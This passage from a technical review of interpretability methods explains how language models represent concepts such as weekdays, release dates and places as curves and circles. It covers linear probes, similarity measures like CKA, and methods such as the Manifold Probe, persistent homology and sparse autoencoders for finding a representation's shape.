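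The model could add a second harmonic, a circle in two further dimensions that the days go around twice each week. Its coordinates are $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, and a third harmonic adds $\cos 3\theta$ and $\sin 3\theta$. Harmonic $k$ contributes $1/(8\sin^2(\pi k/7))$ to the $R^2$ for the day number, and a sum of waves up to harmonic $K$ can cross a threshold up to $2K$ times per week.

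| Harmonics | Dimensions | Switches between yes and no, at most | Separable labellings (of 128) | $R^2$ for day number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 0.66 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 114 | 0.87 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 128 | 1.00 |

With two harmonics, a linear probe can pick out Tuesday and Thursday, because the answer switches between yes and no four times around the week. Picking out Monday, Wednesday and Friday takes six switches and so needs the third harmonic. With three harmonics, the seven days span six dimensions, the most that seven points can span, and a linear probe with a constant can assign them any labels or numbers.

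*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives circles and their harmonics from how often words occur together. The theory covers word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the number of months between them, then each row of the matrix of normalised co-occurrences is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines, so the embedding's principal components are too. The strength of each harmonic in the co-occurrences determines the radius of its circle. Karkada and colleagues prove this for word embeddings. They also find a close match in the activations of large language models, but have no proof for that case.

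Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, examined the months in embeddings based on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia and found two prominent circles. Successive months were a median of 31° apart on one and 66° apart on the other, compared with 30° and 60° on perfect circles. If a representation had only these two circles, evenly spaced and noiseless, a linear probe for the month number would reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.79. A linear probe on that representation could identify the winter months but not the months with 31 days. Whether a month has 31 days changes ten times over the year, so a linear probe would need five harmonics to identify those months.

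### Different shapes, similar scores

If the years of a century are spaced evenly along half a circle, a linear probe for the year reaches an $R^2$ of 0.99, even though the representation is strongly curved. This is because the coordinate along the diameter joining the two ends, plotted against the year, is half a wave from trough to crest, which is nearly a straight line. A high $R^2$ is therefore compatible with a straight line, a half circle, or a curve with many more bends in directions that the probe ignores.

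Modell found an example of the last kind in Llama 2-7b. The data were 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, with activations from the last token of each name. At every layer, the function of the release date that a linear probe could predict best was very close to the date itself, so an ordinary regression on the date scored almost as well. But a linear probe could also read other functions of the date from the activations at layer 16. After a rotation that made them easier to interpret, five functions together roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44 on test data. The regression on the date would have scored about as well if the other functions had been absent.

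A probe's score can even rise as the arrangement gets worse. If the days sit around the circle in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, the day number goes up on one side and down on the other, much like a single wave, and the $R^2$ rises from 0.66 to 0.99. A researcher who ranked layers by this score would rank a layer with the scrambled circle above one with the days in calendar order.

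Middling scores are just as ambiguous. An $R^2$ of 0.66 can come from an exact circle or from a straight line with noise whose standard deviation is 71% of that of the days' positions along the line. The probe's average prediction for each day distinguishes the two cases. On the noisy line, the averages are squeezed towards the middle of the week but stay in order, at 2.0 for Monday, 2.7 for Tuesday and so on. On the circle, they are out of order, with Monday at 3.0 and Tuesday at 1.8. These averages show the curve projected onto the probe's direction, so they can reveal a bend that $R^2$ alone does not. For a cyclic concept, it makes more sense to fit one probe for $\cos\theta$ and another for $\sin\theta$, then compute the angle from their outputs. On the exact circle, both probes reach an $R^2$ of 1.

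Even if a linear probe recovers the sine and cosine, this doesn't show that the days form a circle. A linear probe can recover every function of the day when the seven days are at right angles to one another. Apart from a shift of the centre, that arrangement has all three harmonics with equal radii. If the radii of the second and third harmonics are reduced to 0.3 and 0.1 times the first, the days form a ring in which Monday is about twice as far from Thursday as from Tuesday. Without noise or a penalty on large weights, linear probes do equally well on both arrangements, because they can compensate for a small radius with a large weight. The ring differs in the relative size of its harmonics, which a shape analysis measures.

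Separate probes for each value have the same limitation. Monday is a run of one day, so a line can separate it from the other days on any circle, whether the days are in calendar order or scrambled, and the same is true of the other six. Seven perfect scores therefore give no information about the order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a study of how a language model represents the mean of a Gaussian distribution, distinguishes evidence that the mean is decodable from evidence that its representation is continuous. Probes could distinguish nine means, from 300 to 700, at all layers, which the paper counts as evidence of decodability. It uses other tests for continuity, such as how well a probe for one mean transfers to others. Transfer worked only between nearby means and declined with distance.

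Transfer is informative only if the probe can't remove the order from its scores. On a plain circle of radius 1, a probe that points towards Monday gives Tuesday a score of 0.62, Wednesday −0.22 and Thursday −0.90, so the scores follow the calendar. But once all three harmonics are present, regression without a penalty can output exactly 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day, whatever their radii. The scores then don't reflect the order, even if the days form a clear ring. A strong penalty on the weights prevents this by discouraging the large weights needed to use small harmonics.

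### Concepts with two values

When a concept has only two values, such as true and false, every function of $z$ is a constant plus a multiple of a single yes/no variable. The sum of the terms $u_k f_k(z)$ then reduces to one term, whose direction is the difference between the two centroids. Two points can't form a ring or a bend, so if a linear probe reads the concept, the centroids give no further evidence about its shape. A claim that a model represents truth "as a manifold" therefore needs evidence from either more values, such as degrees of certainty, or the scatter of activations around each centroid.

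The scatter provides at least a test of the assumptions. If $\eta$ is independent of truth, the activations for true and false statements form two clouds of the same size and shape. If one cloud is visibly wider, the simple sum does not describe the model, and a single direction does not fully describe how the two clouds differ.

Scatter also determines how hard the concept is to read. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) extends manifold capacity theory, which measures how well a linear readout can tell classes apart, to continuous variables. The method divides the variable's range into $P$ bins, treats the activations in each bin as a cloud, and projects all the clouds onto random subspaces of fewer and fewer dimensions. It then finds the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear readout within a chosen error still exists at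 least half the time. The capacity is $P$ divided by that number. For spherical clouds, capacity falls as the clouds get wider or spread through more dimensions.

Width matters less when the clouds are parallel. In the theory, the effective radius of the clouds is

$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{R\sqrt{1-\gamma}}{r\sqrt{1-\psi}}$$

where $R$ is their actual radius, $r$ the typical length of the vectors to their centres, $\psi$ the correlation between centres and $\gamma$ the correlation between the clouds' axes. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, every cloud extends along the same directions and the effective radius goes to zero, because one set of weights can ignore those directions for all values at once. The additive model with independent $\eta$ is this favourable case. Scatter does more damage when its directions change with the concept's value. Slatton and colleagues tested their measure on recordings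 from the visual system of macaques, where the capacity for an object's size and position rose from raw pixels to the area called V4 and again to the inferior temporal cortex.

### The price of extra bends

A model can use many dimensions to represent a one-dimensional concept such as time. Modell and colleagues found that one model's loops for weekdays and months look like flat circles when plotted in two dimensions but also bend into a third. The extra bends let a linear probe read more functions of the value. Modell and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a model needs if it represents a value between 0 and 1 as a vector of length 1. Making every polynomial up to order $p$ linearly readable takes $p+2$ dimensions, one for each power of the value from 0 to $p$ and one to keep the length fixed.

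Each added harmonic reduces a linear probe's error by less than the one before. If the 365 dates of a year lie around a circle, a linear probe for the day of the year leaves 39% of the variance unexplained with one harmonic, 24% with two, 11% with five and 6% with ten. The error falls slowly because the day number jumps from 365 to 1 at the new year, and smooth waves can only approximate a jump. A quantity that varies smoothly over the year, such as the length of the day, is close to a single wave and needs little more than one circle. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that the best linear probe on the first $r$ components computes the lowest-frequency terms of the coordinate's Fourier series, so its error consists of the missing higher-frequency terms. Their bound on the squared error falls as $r^{-1/D}$ for a concept with $D$ dimensions. Halving the bound takes about twice as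 many components for dates ($D = 1$) and four times as many for places on a map ($D = 2$).

Noise makes the higher harmonics even less useful, because they tend to have smaller radii. In the model that Karkada and colleagues fit to dates and years, the radius eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. If the three weekday circles have radii of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 along every direction lowers their contributions to $R^2$ from 0.66, 0.20 and 0.13 to 0.59, 0.14 and 0.06. The third circle's contribution falls by more than half, while the first's falls by about a tenth. Storan and colleagues note that the weakest harmonics disappear altogether in embeddings with few dimensions. A probe may therefore fail on a finely alternating question because the harmonic it needs is weak rather than missing, in which case more data or less noise could change the result.

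Each dimension that a concept uses also leaves less room for others. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 2,048 circles at right angles to each other, but for only 682 concepts that use three harmonics each. With superposition, a model can exceed these numbers by letting the subspaces overlap slightly. A bend into another dimension then adds to the interference $\eta$ in every concept whose subspace it overlaps. Whether a bend is worth having depends on which distinctions later layers use. One circle is enough for a model that often has to tell weekends from working days, so the absence of higher harmonics doesn't mean that it represents the days of the week poorly.

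### Similarity measures as averages over probes

Researchers often compare two layers or two networks with a single similarity score. A popular one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether pairs of inputs that are close in one representation are also close in the other. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that this geometric score is also an average over linear probes.

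They take the activations of two networks on the same $M$ inputs, as matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column. A target $t$ assigns a number to each input. For each network they find the linear readout that agrees best with $t$, subject to a penalty on its weights. The readout's outputs on the $M$ inputs are $K_X t$ for one network and $K_Y t$ for the other, where

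$$K_X = \tfrac{1}{M}\, X\, G(X)^{-1} X^\top$$

and the matrix $G(X)$ sets the penalty. The inner product of the two lists of outputs measures how far the readouts agree. Averaged over random targets, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle K_X t,\, K_Y t\rangle = \mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)$$

If the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, dividing the agreement between two networks by the square root of the product of each network's agreement with itself gives linear CKA. If the penalty depends only on the size of the outputs, the same division gives a standard score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares representations after rescaling all their directions to equal variance.

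The weekday example shows how much the choice of penalty matters. Linear CKA gives most weight to functions that a probe can read with small weights, while CCA counts every function that is readable in principle. Linear CKA between the centroids of a plain circle and those of the ring whose second and third harmonics have radii of 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.996, so the two look almost identical, yet a linear probe can separate 44 labellings on the circle and all 128 on the ring. Between the ring and seven days at right angles, linear CKA is only 0.63, although probes without a weight penalty can read exactly the same functions from both. The CCA score for this pair is 1.

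The averaging formula assumes that the target's values on different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Such a random target is no more likely to give Monday and Tuesday similar numbers than Monday and Thursday. Real concepts are rarely like that, so a large difference on the target a researcher cares about may occur despite a high average. For a specific concept, researchers can skip the average and compute $\langle K_X t, K_Y t\rangle$ with the concept's own values as $t$. Harvey and colleagues also sketch a version of the formula for targets that vary smoothly across inputs, but leave its full study to later work. The result covers only finite sets of inputs, and it applies to readouts fitted by regression, not to classifiers.

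Harvey and colleagues prove that similarly shaped representations must have similar linear readouts on average. They measure the difference in shape by the Procrustes distance, which is the distance left between two sets of points after the best possible rotation and reflection of one onto the other. If this distance is small for suitably normalised activations, the average difference between the two networks' readouts must be small too. Similar readouts guarantee a small Procrustes distance only when $K_X$ and $K_Y$ differ in few dimensions. Readouts can also agree without being accurate. For example, if two layers both place the weekdays on a plain circle, their readouts agree perfectly, but neither can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

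## Finding the shape of a representation

A linear probe's score does not show what shape a representation has, so researchers need other methods to find it. Which method to use depends mainly on how much we already know about the concept. Fitting a curve through the average activation for each value requires knowing the order of the values. Clustering works without any labels, but methods that assume less usually need more data.

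| Method | What we must know | What it returns | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids and a spline | Each input's value, the order of the values, and whether they form a cycle | A curve through the averages | Tens of inputs per value, if the sentences match |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | Each input's value and a list of candidate shapes | A score for each shape | Enough labelled inputs to hold some out |
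| Manifold Probe | Each input's value | The readable functions of the value, and the curve or surface they trace | Tens of thousands of labelled inputs |
| Neighbour graph | Which part of the activation carries the concept | Distances along the curve | Points close together along the whole curve |
| Intrinsic dimension and persistent homology | Which part of the activation carries the concept | The number of coordinates; the number of pieces and holes | Points close together, with few outliers |
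| Clustering (NLMCD) | Nothing about the concept | Groups of similar tokens | About 100,000 tokens |
| Grouped sparse-autoencoder directions | Nothing about the concept | Groups of directions that may share a curve | Hundreds of millions of tokens for training |

### Averages and a fitted curve

The simplest procedure is to average the activations for each value and draw a smooth curve through the averages. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They took activations from layer 28 and reduced them to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They then averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer and fitted a cubic spline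 through the averages. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic curves whose slope and curvature match where they join. The spline closes into a loop for weekdays and months but stays open for letters and ages. Adding up many short steps along it gives the distance between two values along the curve.

The number of inputs this takes depends on how well they match across days. Suppose the weekdays form a ring of radius 1, and everything else in the activation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 directions. On the ring, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday. If each centroid averages 20 unrelated sentences, the noise increases these distances to about 2.2 and 2.8, so the ring looks much more like seven equidistant points. With 2,000 sentences per day, the distances fall to 0.89 and 1.96. But if every day uses the same 20 sentences, with only the day's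 name changed, the other content shifts all seven centroids by the same amount and does not change the distances between them, as long as it simply adds to the day's contribution. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used 20 such templates, including "On Monday, she missed her train", to study layer 2 of the same model.

PCA can miss the concept, because the directions with the most variance may reflect something else, such as sentence length. Running PCA on the centroids instead of individual activations avoids this, because averaging removes most of the variation among inputs with the same value.

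The spline is fitted through the values in a preset order. A closed spline can be drawn through any seven points in any order, so a loop is not evidence that the days are in calendar order. One check is whether the shortest closed tour through the centroids follows calendar order. Seven points have 360 possible tours, so if the arrangement had nothing to do with the calendar, the shortest would have a 1 in 360 chance of matching it. Even if it does match, the curve between the centroids is interpolated rather than measured. Gupta and colleagues found that the model's weekdays behave like seven separate states, which is what their title refers to.

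### Scoring competing shapes

When we don't know whether a concept forms a line, a circle or separate clusters, we can fit each shape and compare the results. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, express each hypothesis as a formula for the distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ between two values. For a line, the distance is $|y_i - y_j|$. For a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is the length of the chord between two dates:

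$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j|$$

For clusters, it is 0 between equal values and 1 between different ones. The method then looks for a matrix $W$ that projects the activations $x_i$ into a few dimensions, three in most of their experiments, so that the distances between projected points match the formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2$$

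The score, called stress, is the sum of the squared differences between projected and ideal distances on held-out inputs, divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances. A perfect fit has a stress of zero.

Tiblias and colleagues gave several small language models short texts about three people, each followed by a cue to complete, such as "The first person that took a bus was". At the last token of the prompt, the representations of calendar dates fitted a circle best. When the cue was about who was born in spring, representations of the same dates fitted clusters best. A claim about the shape of "dates" in a model therefore has to specify the token position and the task. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, but Tiblias and colleagues caution that this may be because their examples were spaced logarithmically.

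Different shapes often had similar scores. The score is the negative logarithm of stress, so higher is better. For world cities in Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere scored 2.285 and the runner-up 2.118. Tiblias and colleagues repeated a ten-fold cross-validation five times and then resampled the data 500 times to separate the leading shapes for the time-related tasks. In a control that combined durations with starting dates, Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.17 with the real labels and 0.47 with shuffled ones, so overfitting does not explain the good scores. The researchers suggest that models may build several valid representations of one concept.

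A simpler explanation is that the matrix $W$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a shape fits whenever a linear probe can read its coordinates. If the weekdays form a noiseless ring with all three harmonics, one choice of $W$ turns it into an exact circle, another into a half circle and another into a straight line, so all three hypotheses have zero stress. The same is true if the seven days are at right angles to one another. Low stress for a circle is therefore evidence only that the sine and cosine are linearly readable. Researchers can study the activations' own shape by comparing the distances between centroids before applying $W$.

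### The Manifold Probe

An ordinary probe tests only the function that a researcher thinks to ask about. Modell's Manifold Probe instead learns the target function together with the readout. It requires a value $z_i$ for each activation $x_i$ but no hypothesis about the shape, and its objective is

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

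The first term is the error of a linear readout with weights $w$ and constant $b$, and the second is the usual penalty on large weights. The third penalises sharp bends in $f$, because a sufficiently jagged $f$ could fit chance patterns in the training data.

A probe can predict $f(z) = 0$ perfectly with all its weights at zero, so the method requires each function to have a mean of zero and a variance of one to exclude this useless solution. Each later function must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, or the method would keep returning slight variations of the same function.

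To search over functions, Modell writes each one as a weighted sum of $m$ fixed building blocks, $f(z) = \beta^\top h(z)$. For release dates, the blocks are short overlapping bumps along the time axis. Let $H$ be the matrix whose rows are the blocks' values for each input, and $X$ the matrix of activations, both with their column means subtracted. For any fixed $\beta$, ridge regression gives the best readout, and its predictions are $AH\beta$ with

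$$A = X(X^\top X + \lambda_w I)^{-1}X^\top$$

Substituting this readout into the objective leaves a quadratic expression in $\beta$ alone, $\beta^\top M\beta$, where

$$M = H^\top(I - A)H + \lambda_f S$$

The matrix $S$ expresses the penalty on bending. The variance condition is $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta = 1$ with $\Sigma = H^\top H/n$. Minimising one quadratic expression while holding another fixed is a standard problem, and its solutions satisfy

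$$M\beta = \nu\,\Sigma\beta$$

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. The eigenvectors, in order of increasing eigenvalue $\nu$, give the functions from best to worst predicted. Each eigenvalue is the value of the objective for its function. Without penalties, this value equals $n(1-R^2)$ on the training data, and the method is canonical correlation analysis between the activations and the building blocks.

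A second regression turns the functions into a shape. For each $f_k$ it finds the direction

$$u_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_k(z_i)\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

along which activations move as $f_k$ changes, where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The estimated manifold is $\hat\phi(z) = \sum_k u_k f_k(z)$, the decomposition that determines which functions a probe can read. This second step is essential, because the first might find all the harmonics of a weekday ring equally readable, whatever their radii. The lengths of the $u_k$ then show which one dominates.

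In practice, Modell alternates between two ridge regressions, fitting $w$ with $f$ fixed and then $f$ with $w$ fixed. Modell proves that this reaches the same solution under mild conditions. Alternating makes it easy to choose the two penalties separately for each function. The method needs many more examples than the activations have dimensions, roughly tens of thousands for a large model. When there is less data, Modell recommends first reducing the dimension of the activations with PCA.

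### Decades and states in Llama 2-7b

Modell fitted the probe to the 29,503 dated songs, films and books, and to 17,381 places in the mainland United States with their coordinates. The inputs were names such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" or "Lake of the Ozarks", and he kept half of each dataset for testing. At each layer he added functions until the test $R^2$ stayed below zero, which means the readout did worse than always guessing the average.

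For release dates, the functions beyond the date itself roughly separated the decades. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude. An ordinary probe for those two coordinates, which Gurnee and Tegmark had used earlier on the same data, would therefore have missed this function. Three functions stood out from the rest at every layer. Rotating the top 32 functions so that each was close to zero over most of the map produced many that picked out single states.

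The state functions have two possible explanations. Llama 2-7b may represent positions on a continuous surface that bends enough to make states readable, or it may represent the state as a category, with little information about where in the state a place lies. The Manifold Probe returns a smooth surface in both cases, because it fits only smooth functions of the coordinates. Comparing places within a single state would help to distinguish the two explanations. Release dates raise a similar problem. Performers' names and title styles change from decade to decade, so some of the extra functions may reflect those changes rather than the date.

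### Readable in late layers, steerable only in earlier ones

To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell selected 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade, and put each title in a prompt that the model completes with a release year. At one layer at a time, he changed the activation $x$ at the last token of the title to

$$x + \alpha\,\hat\phi(z), \qquad \alpha = 100$$

for each target year $z$. The curve had three dimensions and was fitted anew for each layer. With 32 layers and 70 target years, this came to 2,240 interventions per prompt. An intervention's score was the probability that the model named a year within two years of the target.

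| Layer (of 32) | How well a linear readout predicts functions of the date | Effect of steering at the title's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | Rises through the first half of the layers | Peaks at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work |
| 16 to 19 | Has levelled off | Drops sharply |
| 20 and later | Stays roughly level | At the baseline without steering |

At layer 25, a probe can read the date from the title's last token about as well as at layer 16, but moving the activation along the fitted curve no longer changes the answer. A researcher who looked only at the probe scores might therefore choose layer 25 to study how the model uses dates, even though there is no sign that the model still uses the date at that position.

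Modell doesn't explain the drop, but the architecture suggests a reason. A change to the title's last token can affect the predicted year only if attention in a later layer carries it to the position where the model makes its prediction. If attention has already copied the date forward by about layer 15, changing the original after that won't affect the prediction. The date remains readable at the title's last token because each layer adds to the residual stream and doesn't have to erase what is already there. Tiblias and colleagues report results that fit this account. They found clear structure at the tokens of a time expression in early layers, and similar structure at later tokens as depth increased. Adding noise to the relevant subspace at the time expression reduced accuracy, most strongly in the first layer. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions made no detectable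 difference.

Alternatively, later layers may read the date from directions outside the three-dimensional curve. Steering at the tokens after the title, in layers 15 to 20, would distinguish the two explanations. If the date information has moved to those tokens, steering should work there in the same layers where it stops working at the title. In either case, the drop is not evidence that the model ignores the date, because the interventions in earlier layers did change its answers.

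The size of the interventions limits what the successful ones show. With $\alpha = 100$, Modell added a hundred times the contribution that the probe estimates for the target year, without removing the original year's contribution, so the activations were probably far from any the model produces on ordinary text. The model still completed the prompt with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the interventions didn't simply break it. They are good evidence that later layers respond to these directions in a way that fits the year, but weaker evidence that the model relies on the much smaller differences between years that occur naturally.

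### Distances along a neighbour graph

A researcher who has already isolated the part of the activation that concerns a concept can find the curve from the points alone. Modell and colleagues connected each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the length of the shortest path through these connections. They used the smallest number of neighbours that kept all the points connected, which was ten for the years in GPT-2 small. Building the graph requires no labels. Researchers use labels afterwards to compare path lengths with distances between the concept's values.

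Path lengths are more informative than straight-line distances because a curve can bend back towards itself. Modell and colleagues assume that the similarity between nearby representations depends only on the distance $d$ between their values. For vectors of length 1, write the cosine similarity as $g(d^2)$, with $g(0) = 1$. Then the squared distance between two nearby representations is

$$\lVert\phi(z)-\phi(z')\rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

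Each short step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding step between values. Adding up the steps gives the same ratio for whole paths, however the curve bends, so a plot of path length against concept distance should be a straight line.

The plot was nearly straight for dates in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, with a correlation of 0.97. It was not straight for years in GPT-2 small, because recent years were further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues then measured the distance between years on the scale $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so it is still a hypothesis to test on other models. If it is right, the reference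 year should change with the model's release date.

A single wrong connection can ruin the estimate. If the curve passes close to itself, so that 1910 and 1990 become neighbours, the path between them shrinks from 80 yearly steps to one, and the same connection shortens many other paths. Modell and colleagues report that researchers often have to remove such connections by hand. Researchers who do this risk removing connections until the graph shows the order they expected.

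### Counting dimensions and holes

Sometimes we want to know only a basic property of the shape, such as whether it is a curve or a surface, or whether it closes into a loop.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the shape. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even though it spans a plane, and adding harmonics makes it span more dimensions without changing this number. One way to estimate it is to count the points $N(r)$ within a small distance $r$ of a given point and then double the distance:

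$$d \approx \log_2\frac{N(2r)}{N(r)}$$

Suppose the dates of a year lie evenly along a curve, and a distance $r$ from one date takes in the five nearest days on either side, or 10 points. Doubling $r$ takes in 20 points, so the dimension $d$ is 1. For towns spread evenly over a map, doubling $r$ takes in four times as many points, so $d = 2$. The estimate depends on the scale. If $r is smaller than the scatter of points around the curve, the estimate gives the dimension of the scatter. If weekday activations formed seven tight clusters, small distances would give the dimension of the clusters. Larger distances would give nothing useful, because seven positions are too few to estimate a dimension from.

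Persistent homology counts pieces and holes at every scale and records how long each one lasts. We choose a distance $\varepsilon$, connect all pairs of points at most $\varepsilon$ apart, fill in every triangle whose three sides are connected (and likewise every solid with more corners), and let $\varepsilon$ grow. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, there are seven separate pieces below $\varepsilon = 0.87$. At 0.87 each day connects to its neighbours, which leaves one piece and one loop. At 1.56 days two steps apart connect as well, but the loop remains because the filled triangles only form a band around the hole. At 1.95 every pair is connected and the hole fills in. The loop lasts from 0.87 to 1.95, which is long compared with the loops that noise tends to produce.

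If the days were at right angles to one another, every pair would connect at the same distance, 1.41, and no loop would appear. Persistent homology can therefore distinguish this arrangement from a ring, which supervised multidimensional scaling can't do. But it doesn't use the labels, so it finds the same loop when the days are in scrambled order around the ring. It also can't detect changes in length that leave the pieces and holes unchanged. For example, Modell and colleagues point out that no topological test can distinguish the plain scale from the logarithmic one for the years.

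Outliers are a serious problem for this method. One stray activation at the centre of the weekday circle is at distance 1 from every day, so the hole fills in at 1.00 instead of 1.95. The loop then lasts only from 0.87 to 1.00, and a researcher could easily dismiss it as noise.

### Clusters without labels

Non-Linear Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (NLMCD), a method from computer vision, starts from activations alone, whereas all the methods above start from a concept that someone has chosen. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) adapted it to language models in *Beyond Linear Concepts*. They sampled 100,000 token positions from 5,000 sentences and recorded the activations at every layer of nine models. UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours, reduced each layer's activations to 50 dimensions. They then used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, to find dense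 groups of at least 50 tokens, leaving the remaining tokens unassigned. The output gives each token a degree of membership in each group.

Specht and colleagues call these groups concept manifolds, but the method doesn't return a curve, an order or a distance between values. It might put all weekdays in one group, split them into seven groups, or leave them unassigned, depending on how common and how tightly packed they are. A concept value that occurs fewer than 50 times in the sample can't form a group of its own. The median share of tokens assigned to a group was 45%, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones.

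The study used NLMCD's groups of tokens to compare layers and models, by checking whether pairs grouped together in one were also grouped together in the other. This score distinguished adjacent layers from the rest more sharply than centred kernel alignment did. On average, a layer's best-matching neighbour scored 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of all layers, compared with 1.3 for the linear version of kernel alignment. That makes the groups useful for detecting changes between layers, but it doesn't show that each group corresponds to a concept. A language model assigned the groups' labels, and the study included no interventions. NLMCD can suggest where to look for a particular concept, but one of the supervised methods would then have to find the shape of its representation.

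### One curve among many dictionary directions

Sparse autoencoders also work without labels. The coefficients on their directions are never negative and mostly zero, so an autoencoder can split a curved representation of one concept across many directions, though researchers often treat each direction as one concept.

A sparse autoencoder can make it hard to see that a model represents the weekdays as a circle. Three directions in the circle's plane, 120° apart, can reconstruct every day with at most two active at once. Seven directions, one pointing at each day, reconstruct the days equally well with only one active at a time. Training rewards sparsity, so an autoencoder with enough capacity will tend to learn the seven. A researcher who inspects them one by one will find a direction for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on, with no sign that they form a circle.

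*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a concept's shape. In capture, a small group of directions spans the whole shape, and the same group is active for every value. In shattering, different directions cover separate parts of the shape. In dilution, many directions cover overlapping parts, and no small group accounts for the whole. The outcome depended on how many directions could be active at once in tests on artificial data, made by adding together known shapes such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Capture was best with about four active directions, while fewer led to shattering and more led to dilution.

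They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and found dilution. The reconstruction of a known shape kept getting more accurate as they added directions, well beyond the number of dimensions that the shape spans. Among the directions for calendar years, some followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same work, describes one direction labelled as cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and another labelled as extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that a scale connects them. So the lack of a single "temperature" direction is not evidence that the model doesn't represent temperature.

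To recover the whole shape, researchers have to find out which directions belong together. The angle between directions is a poor guide, because directions for opposite sides of a ring point in opposite ways. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of activity instead. They set $s_i$ to $+1$ when direction $i$ is active and $-1$ when it is not, and fit

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

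The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a direction is active overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two directions depend on each other after accounting for all the others. Couplings are positive between directions that capture a shape together, because they are active together, and negative between directions that shatter a shape, because when one is active the others are not. Strong couplings of either sign therefore indicate that directions belong to the same group.

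Of five similarity measures compared, these couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated colours, days and temperature most clearly, though the test was small, with only three directions per concept. Without labels, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also recovered a group that nobody had been looking for, which seemed to track the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues describe the approach as a workaround, because directions that respond to several concepts blur the groups. The interpretation of the measurement-error group remains a hypothesis until someone labels new sentences by the imprecision of the measurements they describe and checks that the activations follow that order.

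## Checking that the shape is real

A curve or ring on a plot can come from the analysis instead of the model, and each source of error needs its own check. Principal component analysis can produce arches and waves from data that contain neither. Averages leave out the spread of individual activations. A fit that uses labels can appear to find an order that came from the labels.

### Arches and waves from PCA

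Suppose a model's centroids for the years 1900 to 1999 follow a random walk, so that each year lies one step from the year before, in a random direction. The only pattern is that nearby years are close together. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk. If the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the coordinate on the $k$-th principal component after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to

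$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

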